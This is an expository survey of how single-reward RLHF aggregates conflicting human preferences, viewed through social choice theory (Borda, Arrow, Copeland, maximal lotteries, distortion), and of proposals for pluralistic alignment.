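# Social choice theory on whether single-reward RLHF can serve pluralistic alignment

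## How RLHF turns many people's judgments into one score

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgments of their answers. Developers show annotators two answers to the same prompt and ask which is better. They then fit a function, called the reward model, that predicts these choices by giving each answer to a prompt one number for how desirable it is. Finally, they train the language model towards answers that score highly. In single-reward RLHF, the usual arrangement, developers pool all annotators' comparisons and fit one reward model to them.

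Pooling judgments does little harm where annotators agree and an occasional dissenting label is a mistake. But annotators often disagree, even when trained. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) cites disagreement rates of 37% and 23% from two early RLHF projects that used trained labelers. Some of that disagreement is carelessness, but on politics, religion or manners, some of it arises because people want different things. The standard method treats annotators as interchangeable and their conflicts as noisy readings of one shared truth, according to *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026). If there is no shared truth, fitting the reward settles a conflict by a rule that the developers may never have chosen deliberately.

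The goal of pluralistic alignment is to build models that serve people with conflicting outlooks, and researchers disagree about whether training with a single score can achieve this. Some think a single reward is adequate if developers handle it carefully, others want a different rule for combining preferences, and others want several rewards.

### From comparisons to a policy

RLHF starts with a pretrained language model that developers have fine-tuned on good example answers. This model is a policy, meaning that it assigns a probability to each possible response to a prompt. Annotators compare pairs of its responses, and the share of people who prefer response y to response y′ is the win rate of y over y′.

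To turn win rates into scores, developers nearly always assume the Bradley–Terry model, on which the win rate depends only on the difference between the two rewards:

win rate of y over y′ = exp(r(y)) / (exp(r(y)) + exp(r(y′))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(y) − r(y′))))

Two responses with equal rewards each have a 50% win rate. If one response's reward is higher by 1, its win rate is about 73%, and if it is higher by 2, about 88%. The reward gap is the logarithm of the odds, so if a share w of people prefer y to y′, then r(y) − r(y′) = ln(w / (1 − w)). Training fits the rewards that make the observed choices most likely, by minimising the sum of ln(1 + exp(−gap)) over all comparisons, where the gap is the chosen response's reward minus the rejected one's. A single neural network produces all the rewards, so it also scores responses that nobody has compared.

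The last step is to train the policy for high reward. Developers don't let it chase reward without limit, since the reward model makes mistakes and a hard-driven policy will exploit them. They subtract a penalty for leaving the starting model, and maximise

average reward − (1/b) × KL(policy, starting policy)

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, and b is the strength of optimisation. A large b makes the penalty cheap. If training finds the exact optimum, and the network can represent any distribution, the solution has a closed form:

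policy(y) ∝ starting policy(y) × exp(b × r(y))

Each response keeps its starting probability, multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward.

### What happens to a 60/40 split

If a prompt has two possible answers, equally likely under the starting model, and 60% of people prefer the first, the odds in its favour are 1.5 to 1. The Bradley–Terry fit therefore sets the reward gap at ln 1.5, about 0.41. Under the closed form, the trained model gives the two answers in the ratio 1.5^b to 1. At b = 1 that is 60/40, the same split as among the people. At b = 5 it is about 88/12, and at b = 10 about 98/2. The reward model records the disagreement accurately in all three cases, but the optimisation removes more of it as b increases.

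Xiao and colleagues call the extreme form of this "preference collapse", where the model almost entirely disregards the minority's preference. They point out that with no penalty, even a 51/49 split leads the model to always give the majority's answer.

They also give the best defence of the single reward. They define a preference-matching policy as one that gives each response with probability proportional to exp(r(y)). With two answers, this reproduces the split in people's preferences. A single reward contains enough information to do this, so collapse by itself doesn't show that one score is not enough. They ask for matching only on prompts with no single correct answer, where the response depends on opinion or taste.

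The defence depends on the starting model as well as on a modest b. In the example, the starting model gave the answers equal probability, which real models seldom do. The table shows the final probability of the majority's answer for different starting probabilities, with the same 60/40 split among people.

| Strength b | Starts at 20% | Starts at 50% | Starts at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 60% | 86% |
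| 5 | 65% | 88% | 97% |
| 10 | 94% | 98% | over 99% |

The table shows 60% only in the middle column, at b = 1. A strength of about 4.4 would happen to produce a 60/40 split from a start of 20%, but no positive strength would do so from 80%. Since starting points vary from prompt to prompt, no single value of b corrects them all. The penalty therefore carries the starting model's bias into the trained model even when the reward is perfect, which is the main result of Xiao and colleagues.

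Their remedy is to replace the penalty with one that makes the matching policy optimal. They found that, apart from terms that don't affect the solution, the only such penalty is −ln policy(y), whose average is the entropy of the policy, a measure of how spread out it is. Because this penalty doesn't depend on the starting model, it wrecked the text when applied directly to OPT-1.3B, a small language model. Perplexity, a measure of how improbable each successive word is, was about 2,344, against about 7 for ordinary RLHF. So they kept the entropy term only for responses to which the starting model gives a reasonably high probability, and used the ordinary penalty for the rest. That version cut the measured divergence from the reward model's preferences, where zero would be a perfect match, from 2.23 to 1.57 on Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 on OPT-1.3B.

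These are small models, and the measure compares the trained policy with the reward model, not with people. It also compares whole strings of text, and a string's probability shrinks as it gets longer. Two answers expressing the same opinion can therefore have very different probabilities, so a better match on strings need not mean the opinions match better.

Disagreement among annotators can also be lost before the reward is fitted. According to Halpern and colleagues, many prominent deployments first take a majority vote among annotators. A 60/40 split is then recorded only as a win for the majority's choice, and no choice of b or penalty can recover the 40%.

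With more than two answers, preference matching is exact only where the win rates fit a Bradley–Terry model. Suppose 60% of people prefer A to B and 60% prefer B to C. Under Bradley–Terry the odds multiply (1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25), so 69% must prefer A to C. If they do, preference matching gives A, B and C probabilities of about 47%, 32% and 21%, and the probabilities of any two answers are in the same ratio as the shares of people who prefer each one to the other. But people's preferences may not fit this pattern. If only half of them prefer A to C, no three rewards can reproduce all three win rates, and the fitted rewards are a compromise. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment* that nobody yet knows how to define the policy that should be matched in such cases.

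Majority cycles, in which majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, are the hardest preferences to fit with a single reward. A group can have such a cycle even when each member's preferences are consistent. Rewards are numbers, so if A's reward is higher than B's and B's is higher than C's, A's must also be higher than C's. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) notes that Bradley–Terry preferences therefore never contain a cycle.

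### Voters, alternatives and Arrow's theorem

Cycles are an old subject in social choice theory, the mathematical study of how groups combine preferences. The theory starts from a set of voters, a set of alternatives (such as candidates in an election) and an aggregation rule, which takes the voters' rankings and returns a winner, a collective ranking or a set of scores. The winner can depend on the rule. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with 23 voters and three alternatives in which the majorities form a cycle and three well-known rules pick three different winners from the same ballots.

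In social choice terms, RLHF is a vote in which the annotators are the voters, the responses are the alternatives, and fitting the reward model is the voting rule. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) argues that every objective for learning from preferences contains a collective decision rule, whether or not its designers intended one. Under ideal conditions, the rule in a Bradley–Terry fit is close to the Borda count, which ranks responses by their average win rate.

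RLHF only partly resembles an election. *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (Dai and Fleisig, 2024) points out that an election has a short, fixed list of candidates and voters who can rank all of them. In RLHF, the possible responses are unlimited, each annotator sees only a few, and the annotators may not resemble the wider population. An election also needs only a winner, whereas a reward model must score responses that did not exist when the annotators gave their judgments. Theorems about elections therefore need some adapting before they apply to RLHF.

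The theorem that people most often bring up is Kenneth Arrow's, from 1951. Arrow asked for a rule that turns individual rankings of three or more alternatives into a collective ranking and meets these conditions:

- It works for any combination of individual rankings.
- The collective ranking is complete and transitive: it compares every pair, and if A ranks above B and B above C, then A ranks above C.
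- If everyone prefers A to B, so does the collective ranking.
- The collective order of A and B depends only on how individuals order A and B, and not on what they think of C. This is the independence of irrelevant alternatives.

Arrow proved that the only rules meeting all of them are dictatorships, in which one person's strict preferences always prevail.

*AI Alignment and Social Choice* (2023) was an early paper to apply Arrow's theorem to RLHF, along with a theorem by Amartya Sen. Sen showed that a rule which accepts any preferences and respects unanimity can guarantee at most one person a protected sphere of individual choice. Dai and Fleisig warn against concluding from these results that no democratic training of AI is possible, since which conditions matter depends on the decision at hand. Conitzer and colleagues explain that the usual way around Arrow's theorem is to weaken its independence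 condition, so that opinions about option C can affect how A and B are ranked.

Single-reward RLHF implicitly takes this way out. One number per response always gives a complete and transitive ranking (apart from ties), and no annotator is a dictator, so the method has to give up independence or unanimity. Under the same ideal conditions, it keeps unanimity and gives up independence, because whether A outscores B can depend on which other responses the developers included in the comparisons. Most serious voting rules also give up independence, so this is not scandalous. But a developer choosing a loss function does not normally have to defend the choice, as an electoral authority choosing a voting rule would.

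### Three kinds of pluralism

Whether one reward is enough also depends on how the model should handle disagreement. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three aims, and most later work has adopted its terms. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) illustrates these aims with the question of whether a city should expand its car-free streets.

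An Overton pluralistic model presents the whole range of reasonable answers: expand broadly, expand with exemptions, or keep the present access. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of opinions that a public finds acceptable at a given time. Deciding which answers are reasonable is difficult, and a window drawn too wide makes fringe views look as credible as the others.

A steerable model adopts a perspective on request. For example, when asked to put access for people with limited mobility first, it reasons faithfully from that priority. Someone must decide which perspectives to allow, and a model that has only a group's label to go on may produce stereotypes.

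A distributionally pluralistic model gives answers in the proportions found in a population. If half the residents favour broad expansion, half the model's answers will too. This suits simulated surveys better than advice, because harmful opinions also appear in proportion. It also requires a specified population. Wu and Bodhwani show that a model can match the overall proportion while misrepresenting every group. If 80% of one group and 20% of an equally large group favour an option, a model that swaps the two groups still produces the correct overall figure of 50%.

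Distributional, steerable and Overton pluralism require different things from the reward. In the 60/40 example, preference matching would achieve distributional pluralism, but fewer users would get the answer they prefer. If each user receives a random draw from a 60/40 policy, 52% get their preferred answer (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4), compared with 60% if the model always gives the majority's answer. A steerable model that was given each user's preference could in principle satisfy them all. Overton pluralism might need no change to the reward, because a single long answer can contain several views and annotators may like such answers. Sorensen and colleagues say that RLHF may already push models towards Overton pluralism, but that this needs study.

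### Aggregation and representation

An AI system can handle disagreement by aggregation, which combines conflicting preferences into one ranking, score or policy, or by representation, which keeps them distinct as several rewards, models or answers. Single-reward RLHF aggregates early, so no later step can use what the pooled score leaves out.

Voting experts and pluralists overlap in what they propose. Conitzer and colleagues, who argue for choosing the aggregation rule openly, also consider rules that return several answers at once, policies that randomise between answers, and separate AI systems for groups that can't agree. *Modular Pluralism* (2024), a design that keeps a separate small model for each community, still averages the models' answer distributions with population weights when it has to represent everyone. A system that represents disagreement must at some point produce an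 answer, and the weights it uses to do so are also an aggregation rule.

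## Proofs about how a single reward combines conflicting preferences

A reward model takes a prompt and a response as input, but nothing about the person who judged them. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use the term "hidden context" for any information that affects people's judgments but is missing from the reward model's input. The main example is the annotator's identity. Another is the instruction the annotator followed. In one public dataset, annotators compared some responses on helpfulness and others on harmlessness, and a reward model trained on the mixture gets no label showing which criterion they used.

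Let u(y, z) be the utility of response y in context z, where z could stand for a particular annotator. In each context, the annotator picks the response with the higher utility. Pooled data contains only win rates. The win rate of y over y′ is the share of contexts in which u(y, z) is higher than u(y′, z), with ties counting as half. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove which voting rule a reward model follows when it combines these win rates.

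### The Borda theorem

The theorem is that a fitted Bradley–Terry reward ranks responses in exactly the order of their Borda scores, or average win rates. It assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons of every pair, and a separate, freely adjustable reward for each response. The proof is short:

1. At the minimum of the loss, changing any single reward brings no improvement. Setting the derivative with respect to r(y) to zero gives: the sum over other responses z of [σ(r(y) − r(z)) − win rate of y over z] = 0, where σ is the logistic function.
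2. The fitted rewards therefore reproduce each response's average win rate exactly, even if they get the individual win rates wrong.
3. Count a comparison of y with itself as a tie, which adds ½ to both totals. The average of σ(t − r(z)) over all responses z is now one function f(t), the same for every y, and y's average win rate equals f(r(y)).
4. Since f is strictly increasing, a higher average win rate means a higher reward, and the reverse.

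If a response wins every comparison, its best-fitting reward is infinite. Siththaranjan and colleagues keep the reward finite by adding a small penalty on large rewards, which doesn't change the ranking.

Most of this is much older than RLHF. Halpern and colleagues trace the equation in the first step to Ernst Zermelo's 1929 work on scoring tournaments, which Bradley and Terry, and later Lester Ford, rediscovered in the 1950s. These authors assumed that the win rates came from a Bradley–Terry model. Anderson and colleagues stated the result in nearly its present form in 2009, and Siththaranjan and colleagues brought it to RLHF.

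### Twenty-three voters

The 23-voter example of Conitzer and colleagues illustrates the theorem. Four voters rank the responses ABC, four ACB, nine BCA, four CAB and two CBA. A beats B by 12 to 11, B beats C by 13 to 10, and C beats A by 15 to 8, so the majority preferences form a cycle. If a response gets one point each time a voter ranks it above another response, C gets 25 points, B 24 and A 20. The Bradley–Terry fit puts the responses in the same order, with rewards of about 0.12 for C, 0.06 for B and −0.17 for A.

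| Comparison | Actual win rate | Win rate under the fitted rewards |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 52% | 44% |
| B over C | 57% | 49% |
| C over A | 65% | 57% |

The fit lowers each pairwise win rate along the cycle by eight percentage points. This leaves every response's average win rate unchanged, as the proof requires, but reverses two of the three majorities.

Other rules produce different orders. Instant runoff eliminates C, which has the fewest first places, and A then beats B by 12 to 11, so the order is A, B, C. Ranked pairs accepts the majorities from largest to smallest and skips any that would complete a cycle. It accepts C over A and B over C and skips A over B, so the order is B, C, A. Developers with only pooled comparisons could run ranked pairs but not instant runoff, which requires each voter's next choice. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that among rules that award fixed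 points for each place in a ranking, Borda is the only one, apart from rescalings of it, whose result can be computed from win rates alone.

The example also shows that Borda violates Arrow's independence condition. C receives a higher reward than B when A is included, but if the developers had left A out of the comparisons, B would have beaten C by 13 to 10 and received the higher reward. Borda also gives annotators a reason to misreport their preferences, which is a problem for any proposal to treat annotation as voting.

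### Borda scores and average utility

A natural standard for a reward is average utility across the population. Siththaranjan and colleagues use a hypothetical college admissions chatbot to show how far Borda can depart from this standard. The chatbot's developers ask users whether they like seeing information about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Most users come from high-income families and would rather see something else.

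Suppose, for illustration, that 80% of users lose 0.05 units of utility from seeing the grant information and 20% gain 0.8. The average effect is 0.8 × (−0.05) + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.12, so including it is better on average. But the response that includes it has a win rate of 20%, so its reward is about 1.39 lower than the alternative's. If the starting model gives the two responses equal probability, optimisation at strength b = 5 reduces the probability of the response with this information to about 0.1%.

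The gap arises because a comparison records which response a person prefers but not by how much. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that a Borda score equals the response's average percentile in people's own rankings. Once a response is at the top of someone's ranking, benefiting that person more doesn't raise its score. This isn't always a fault because, as they point out, average utility gives the most weight to the people with the most extreme preferences, and catering to them could be dangerous.

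They also prove that the two standards agree under some conditions. Suppose each response's utility is its average plus a random deviation, and the deviations are independent and have the same distribution for every response. Suppose also that the difference between two deviations is equally likely to be positive or negative and often falls near zero. If y has a higher average than y′, then y beats y′ more than half the time and is at least as likely as y′ to beat any third response, so its Borda score is higher. Ordinary noise in judgment may meet these conditions, but the Pell Grant case doesn't, because opinions about the grant information are much more spread out and lopsided than opinions about most other content.

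Borda can go wrong even when the majority and the average agree, as another of their examples shows. The table gives the utility of three responses for three groups.

| | P | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% of people | 10 | 3 | 2 |
| 30% of people | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| 10% of people | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Average utility | 6 | 2.8 | 2 |
| Borda score | 60% | 65% | 25% |

P has the highest average utility and beats both rivals by majority, but Q gets the highest reward because it beats R so heavily.

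The same table contains the best argument for Borda. Everyone ranks Q first or second, whereas 40% rank P last. Halpern and colleagues describe Borda as favouring broadly acceptable responses over responses that a narrower majority backs strongly. Developers may want this for a chatbot that gives everyone the same answer on a divisive question. Borda is usually criticised for rewarding blandness, which matters more when people ask for a poem or an original argument.

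Even a better method could not, in general, recover average utility from the same comparisons, and an example with two responses proves it. The example has two populations, and the first response is worth 0 to everyone in both. In one population, the second response is worth 3 to half the people and −1 to the other half, so it is better by 1 on average. In the other, it is worth 1 to half and −3 to the other half, so it is worse by 1 on average. Both populations produce a win rate of 50%. Any deterministic method must give the same answer for both, so it gets at least one of them wrong, however much data it has.

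This is a limit on the data, so it also applies to several rewards fitted to the same anonymous comparisons. It doesn't determine a method's distortion, which is how much utility the method loses in the worst case. Collecting more information can help. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that fitting a reward to people's numerical utilities by least squares would recover the average, though real ratings would only do this if people used the scale in the same way. Halpern and colleagues report that two comparisons from each annotator, instead of one, can be enough to identify the mix of preferences in a population, under some assumptions about how preferences are structured.

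### Majority labels and Copeland's rule

Social choice theorists call a response that beats every rival by majority, as P does, a Condorcet winner. Many think a good rule must always choose it, and Borda does not always do so. Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) reply in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* that RLHF usually does choose it in practice. They assume that exactly one annotator judges each pair of responses, which they consider realistic because a second judgment would double the cost, and they allow that the annotators' judgments may contain cycles.

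Under this assumption every win rate in the data is 0 or 1, so a response's average win rate depends only on how many comparisons it won. Ranking responses by their number of majority wins is Copeland's rule, which always puts a Condorcet winner first. The reward still follows Borda, consistent with the Borda theorem, but Borda and Copeland give the same ranking on this kind of data.

The guarantee is limited because one person's choice counts as the "majority" for each pair, so the Condorcet winner in the data may not be the one in the population. If a different random annotator judged each pair in the table above, P would win both of its comparisons only 36% of the time (0.6 × 0.6).

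For data with several annotators per pair, Xiao and colleagues propose replacing the votes with the majority's choice before fitting the reward model. They prove that the rewards follow Copeland's rule for the whole group if every annotator's complete ranking is available and each response has its own free reward. The resulting ranking respects unanimous preferences and puts any Condorcet winner first, and P now gets the highest reward. This gives some justification to developers who already take majority votes for other reasons.

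Majority labels don't help the low-income students, however, because they discard the preferences of the 20% who want the grant information. They also don't settle the 23-voter case, where each response wins one comparison and loses one. Copeland's rule ties all three responses, so their fitted rewards are equal and training on them leaves the starting policy unchanged. The model would keep whatever preferences among the responses it had from pretraining. Other majority-based rules, such as maximal lotteries, treat cycles differently.

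### Near-duplicate responses

Near-identical options are rare in elections but common among language model responses. Suppose the developers add C′, a paraphrase of C, to the 23-voter example. Everyone ranks C′ next to C, and voters split evenly between the two. C gains 11.5 points from its comparison with C′ and now has 36.5. B beats C′ by 13 to 10 and takes the lead with 37, even though no voter has changed their opinion of the original responses. Adding C′ also breaks the three-way tie under Copeland's rule, because B now has two majority wins.

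Halpern and colleagues argue that this matters for RLHF because the candidate responses are sampled from a model. The number of paraphrases of each answer depends on how the model writes and how developers filter its output, and has little to do with what people want. Halpern and colleagues describe a standard from Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang that would avoid the problem. It requires that adding a near-copy of a response give the copy almost the same reward as the original and leave all other rewards almost unchanged. Ordinary Bradley–Terry fitting does not meet this standard.

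Procaccia and his coauthors also propose a remedy, which treats responses as points in a space and weights each one by how much of the space lies closer to it than to any other response. Each comparison counts in proportion to the product of the two responses' weights. Near-copies divide one region, so they share one response's influence. If C and C′ split C's former weight equally, C regains its lead over B. The method provably meets the standard if win rates change smoothly across the space. But it requires choosing the space and the measure of distance, and a poor choice could treat two answers as near-copies when one contains a crucial "not" that the other lacks.

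### Unanimity and the form of the reward

So far we have assumed that each response's reward can be set independently. A Bradley–Terry fit then always respects unanimity. If everyone prefers y to y′, then anyone who prefers y′ to a third response also prefers y to it, so y has the higher Borda score. This guarantee can fail in a real reward model, which computes all rewards from shared parameters.

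*Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) studies the simplest case, in which a reward is a weighted sum of a response's features. Developers get something close to this if they keep a pretrained network fixed and train only a final linear layer. The following example, simplified from the paper's construction, has four responses and two features. One group, with 60% of the people, weights the features 0.1 and 1, and the other 40% weight them −1 and 0.

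| Response | Features | Utility to the 60% | Utility to the 40% | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 1) | 1.2 | −2 | 0.5 |
| B | (1, 1) | 1.1 | −1 | 0.3 |
| C | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | (−0.001, 0.001) | 0.0009 | 0.001 | −0.0001 |

Everyone prefers D to C, but the fitted reward, with weights of about 0.2 and 0.1, ranks C higher. The groups disagree on every other pair, and the responses in those pairs are far apart, so those comparisons dominate the loss and largely determine the two weights. C and D are so close together that ranking them in the wrong order adds almost nothing to the loss.

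Ge and colleagues prove that such an example exists for every loss function in a broad convex family that includes the Bradley–Terry loss. With a linear reward, training on majority labels restores the majority's ranking whenever that ranking is consistent and the features can express it. But no linear rule that uses only the direction of each majority can guarantee that unanimous preferences are respected, because it treats a 51% majority the same as a 100% one.

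These are existence proofs and don't show how often real reward models make such errors. Large groups of annotators are also rarely unanimous. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) makes the result more relevant by treating written principles as the voters. With only a few principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, unanimity is common, and a violation gives the higher reward to a response that is both less helpful and more toxic.

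The failure also occurs with rewards more complex than linear ones, including polynomials of any fixed degree, and neural networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least two, if their parameters are bounded. For each model size, there is a dataset that produces the failure, but a larger model might handle that same dataset.

Their more hopeful result is that, for linear rewards and under some further assumptions, unanimity holds if the compared pairs are all the same distance apart in feature space and differ equally often in every direction. No disputed direction can then outweigh the others, and the guarantee extends to pairs outside the training data. Even then, the majority's ranking can lose. Real data is much less uniform, so for now the result is mainly a reason to try reweighting or selecting comparisons.

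In *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) split a reward model's avoidable loss into embedding loss, which comes from treating different responses as the same, and agreement cost, which comes from preferences that no single score can fit, such as cycles. As the model's representation of responses gets finer, embedding loss shrinks, but agreement cost tends to grow because more cycles become visible.

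The paper illustrates this with a cycle of three responses, each preferred to the next by a two-thirds majority. A coarse representation that merges two of the responses must wrongly predict an even split between them. A finer one separates all three, but no rewards can fit a cycle exactly, so the best fit gives all three the same reward.

In experiments on synthetic data and on people's preferences about jokes, sushi and chatbot answers, Dong and colleagues often found the lowest total loss at an intermediate level of detail. Moving to a finer representation cannot raise the best achievable loss if it keeps every distinction the coarser one makes, because a reward built on it can ignore the extra detail. Any increase must come from how the rewards were fitted or restricted, rather than from the extra detail itself. In the three-response cycle, the total loss is the same for both representations,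 but the finer one turns embedding loss into agreement cost. A larger reward model can correct errors like the one with C and D, but it cannot remove the eight-point errors in the 23-voter example, where every response already had its own reward.

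## Proposals to choose the aggregation rule openly

Since pooled training already amounts to a vote, Conitzer and colleagues argue that developers should deliberately choose the voting rule, who votes, and what question voters answer. They expect this to make AI systems fairer and more widely accepted, and also more accurate, since a varied group is less likely to miss something important.

Developers have mostly recruited annotators through crowd-work platforms and contractors. Conitzer and colleagues would instead start from everyone the system affects. Developers could then draw a representative sample, as organisers of citizens' assemblies do, or let people elect representatives or delegate their vote. The feedback should be natural to give, informative about people's values and usable in training. Sorting responses alphabetically, for example, would be easy and usable but reveal nothing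 about values. Annotators might choose their own format, such as a ranking, a rating or a written comment, and a language model could translate it into ratings.

### Where to put the vote

The simplest of these designs adds a jury to ordinary RLHF. Several people rank the same set of responses to a prompt, a voting rule combines their rankings into one, and developers train the reward model on the result. Because the jurors give full rankings, developers could use instant runoff, which can't be computed from pooled pairwise comparisons. A flexible enough reward model should also preserve the order the voting rule produced, because a single ranking contains no disagreement for the Bradley–Terry fit to aggregate. But the collective ranking doesn't record whether a response won by 51% or 99%, and a jury costs more than a single annotator.

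Another design keeps individuals distinct for longer:

1. Developers train a model to predict the rating that a person with given characteristics would give a response.
2. They draw a large set of characteristics that is representative of the affected population.
3. For each response, they predict everyone's rating and combine the ratings with a welfare function, such as the mean or the median.
4. The result is the reward for ordinary reinforcement learning.

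This design can correct for an unrepresentative pool of annotators, and it forces developers to state the welfare function. That choice can change the result, as in the Pell Grant example, where using the mean would include the grant information and using the median would leave it out. The design depends on having characteristics that predict people's opinions, and using the mean also requires their ratings to be on a comparable scale.

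Both designs give each response a single number, so they still can't express a majority cycle. Conitzer and colleagues also suggest simulating a vote over whole sets of responses. During training, predicted ratings would be used to choose a winning response to each prompt, and the model would learn to imitate the winners. Alternatively, developers could skip this fine-tuning and hold the vote whenever a user enters a prompt. The pretrained model would write many candidate answers, simulated voters would rate them, and the system would return the winner. Developers could then change the rule or the electorate without retraining, but 20 candidates and 100 voters would require 2,000 predicted ratings per prompt.

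The simulated vote could use a multi-winner rule that chooses three answers and merges them into one list, which is close to Overton pluralism. It could also use a random rule, so that the answer varies. Conitzer and colleagues also consider building several AI systems, so that groups that disagree don't have to share one. They warn that this could divide people unnecessarily and create AIs with conflicting goals.

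The papers that propose these designs do not test them. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing them. It fitted separate preferences for each participant in four datasets of real choices, about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot responses, and calculated how different rules would affect each person. In the chatbot data, with 2,387 annotators, both pooled RLHF and the rule that maximises average utility left some people worse off than random answers would. Setting a minimum level of welfare for everyone removed the worst harms but lowered the average, mainly because protecting a small number of people made the rest much worse off. The study did not train a language model under each rule, but its calculations show developers who would be worse off under a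 proposed rule and by how much.

### Strategic feedback

If annotators know that their feedback decides how a model behaves, some may exaggerate. In an example from Conitzer and colleagues, one evaluator thinks a response deserves a 3 and expects two others to each give it a 6. If the evaluator reports 3, the mean is 5. If they report 0, the mean falls to 4, which is closer to their own view. The median is 6 in both cases, so the evaluator would gain nothing by exaggerating if the median were used.

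This protection covers only people who want to move the median rating towards their own, but an annotator may care more about which response wins. Suppose she rates X at 7 and Y at 8, while two other annotators rate X at 5 and 9 and Y at 4 and 6. The medians are 7 for X and 6 for Y, so X wins. If she reports 0 for X instead, its median falls to 5 and Y, her favourite, wins. By the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, every reasonable voting rule that picks one winner sometimes rewards misreporting.

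In a random dictatorship, the system picks a participant by lottery and does what that person wants, so nobody gains by lying. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that pooled RLHF has the same effect on everyone's welfare as letting a randomly chosen annotator settle each comparison. They assume that utilities are linear in a response's features, that users' prompts resemble the training prompts, and that the model chooses between two responses with the Bradley–Terry probabilities. If honest annotators also always choose the response they prefer, pooled RLHF gives nobody a reason to lie. Borda voting does give people a reason to lie. The difference comes from how the model's policy chooses responses, so annotators can again gain by exaggerating once stronger optimisation concentrates probability on the response with the highest reward.

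Developers might also accept a small incentive to lie. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) defines a relaxed standard that limits how much an annotator can gain by lying, and proposes meeting it approximately by taking a median of the preferences fitted to individual annotators. Medians and random dictatorships resist exaggeration because they ignore how strongly people claim to feel. They also ignore the low-income students' honest report that the grant information matters a lot to them.

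### Maximal lotteries and Nash learning

Some researchers propose dropping the single score and working directly with win rates. One option is a maximal lottery, a probability distribution over responses that no other distribution beats by majority margin on average. When one response is drawn from each of two distributions, the margin is the number of people who prefer the first response minus the number who prefer the second.

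Among the 23 voters, A beats B by 1 vote, B beats C by 3, and C beats A by 7. In a three-way cycle, each response's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two, so the lottery gives A 3/11, B 7/11 and C 1/11. Against a model that always answers A, the lottery loses by 1 vote when it draws B (probability 7/11) and wins by 7 when it draws C (probability 1/11), which averages to zero. It also breaks even against B and against C, so no mixture of the three can beat it on average.

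C, the Borda winner, gets the least weight. Someone who values broad support may find this perverse, since C has the highest average win rate. The defence is that 13 of the 23 voters would have reason to prefer a model that always answered B to one that always answered C.

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) argues that this rule suits language models, partly because it needs only pairwise comparisons, which developers already collect. The rule also handles exact duplicates well. If C′ is a copy of C, the two share C's 1/11 and the other probabilities stay the same. But Halpern and colleagues point out that near-copies can change the lottery, however close they are to the original.

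A maximal lottery gives all the probability to a response that beats every other by majority, so a 60/40 split becomes 100/0. It mixes responses only when there is no such winner, so it is not a form of distributional pluralism. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* shows that, with random preferences, a majority cycle somewhere among the responses becomes almost certain as the number of responses grows. Real preferences are less random, and a cycle among poor responses doesn't matter if one good response beats them all.

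Nash learning from human feedback, introduced by Munos and colleagues, applies the same idea to language models. Developers train a model to predict which of two responses people prefer. They then treat training as a game between two policies, each rewarded for producing the response that people prefer, and look for an equilibrium, where neither policy can improve its win rate by changing. In practice, they train a policy against opponents built from its own versions. The training objective usually penalizes both policies for moving away from the starting model. Without that penalty, the equilibrium over a fixed list of responses to one prompt is a maximal lottery.

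The method still needs accurate win rates, which sparse data may not provide. *Robust Nash Alignment under Preference Uncertainty* (2026) proposes optimising against the worst case among all plausible sets of win rates. This protects against errors in estimating what people prefer, but it doesn't give a minority any more say.

### Guarantees on average utility

Comparisons between two responses can't always show which has the higher average utility. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) measure how much utility different methods lose as a result. A method's distortion is the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility the method delivers. A distortion of 2 means the method always delivers at least half the best achievable average.

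They put each person's utilities between 0 and 1 and assume that each person chooses according to their own Bradley–Terry model, with β × (u(x) − u(y)) in place of the reward gap. A higher β makes people's choices less random; it is unrelated to b, the strength of optimisation. At β = 4.6, a person picks the best possible response over the worst possible one 99% of the time.

The randomness helps because it reveals something about how strongly people feel. In the Pell Grant example, the response with grant information had a win rate of 20% because everyone always chose the response they preferred. At β = 4.6, the users who slightly dislike it would reject it only 56% of the time, while those who need it would choose it 98% of the time. Its win rate would be 55%, and both RLHF and Nash learning would favour it. As β rises, choices become more certain and this information disappears, so the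 guarantees get weaker.

Some loss is unavoidable. Suppose about 19% of people value response S at 1 and every other response at 0, while the other 81% value S at 0 and every other response at 0.1. At β = 4.6, every win rate is 50%, so the data don't distinguish S from the other responses, even though its average utility is 0.19 and theirs is 0.08. Gölz and colleagues use cases like this to prove that no method can guarantee a distortion below about β/2 from one comparison per person. At β = 4.6, the exact limit is about 2.34.

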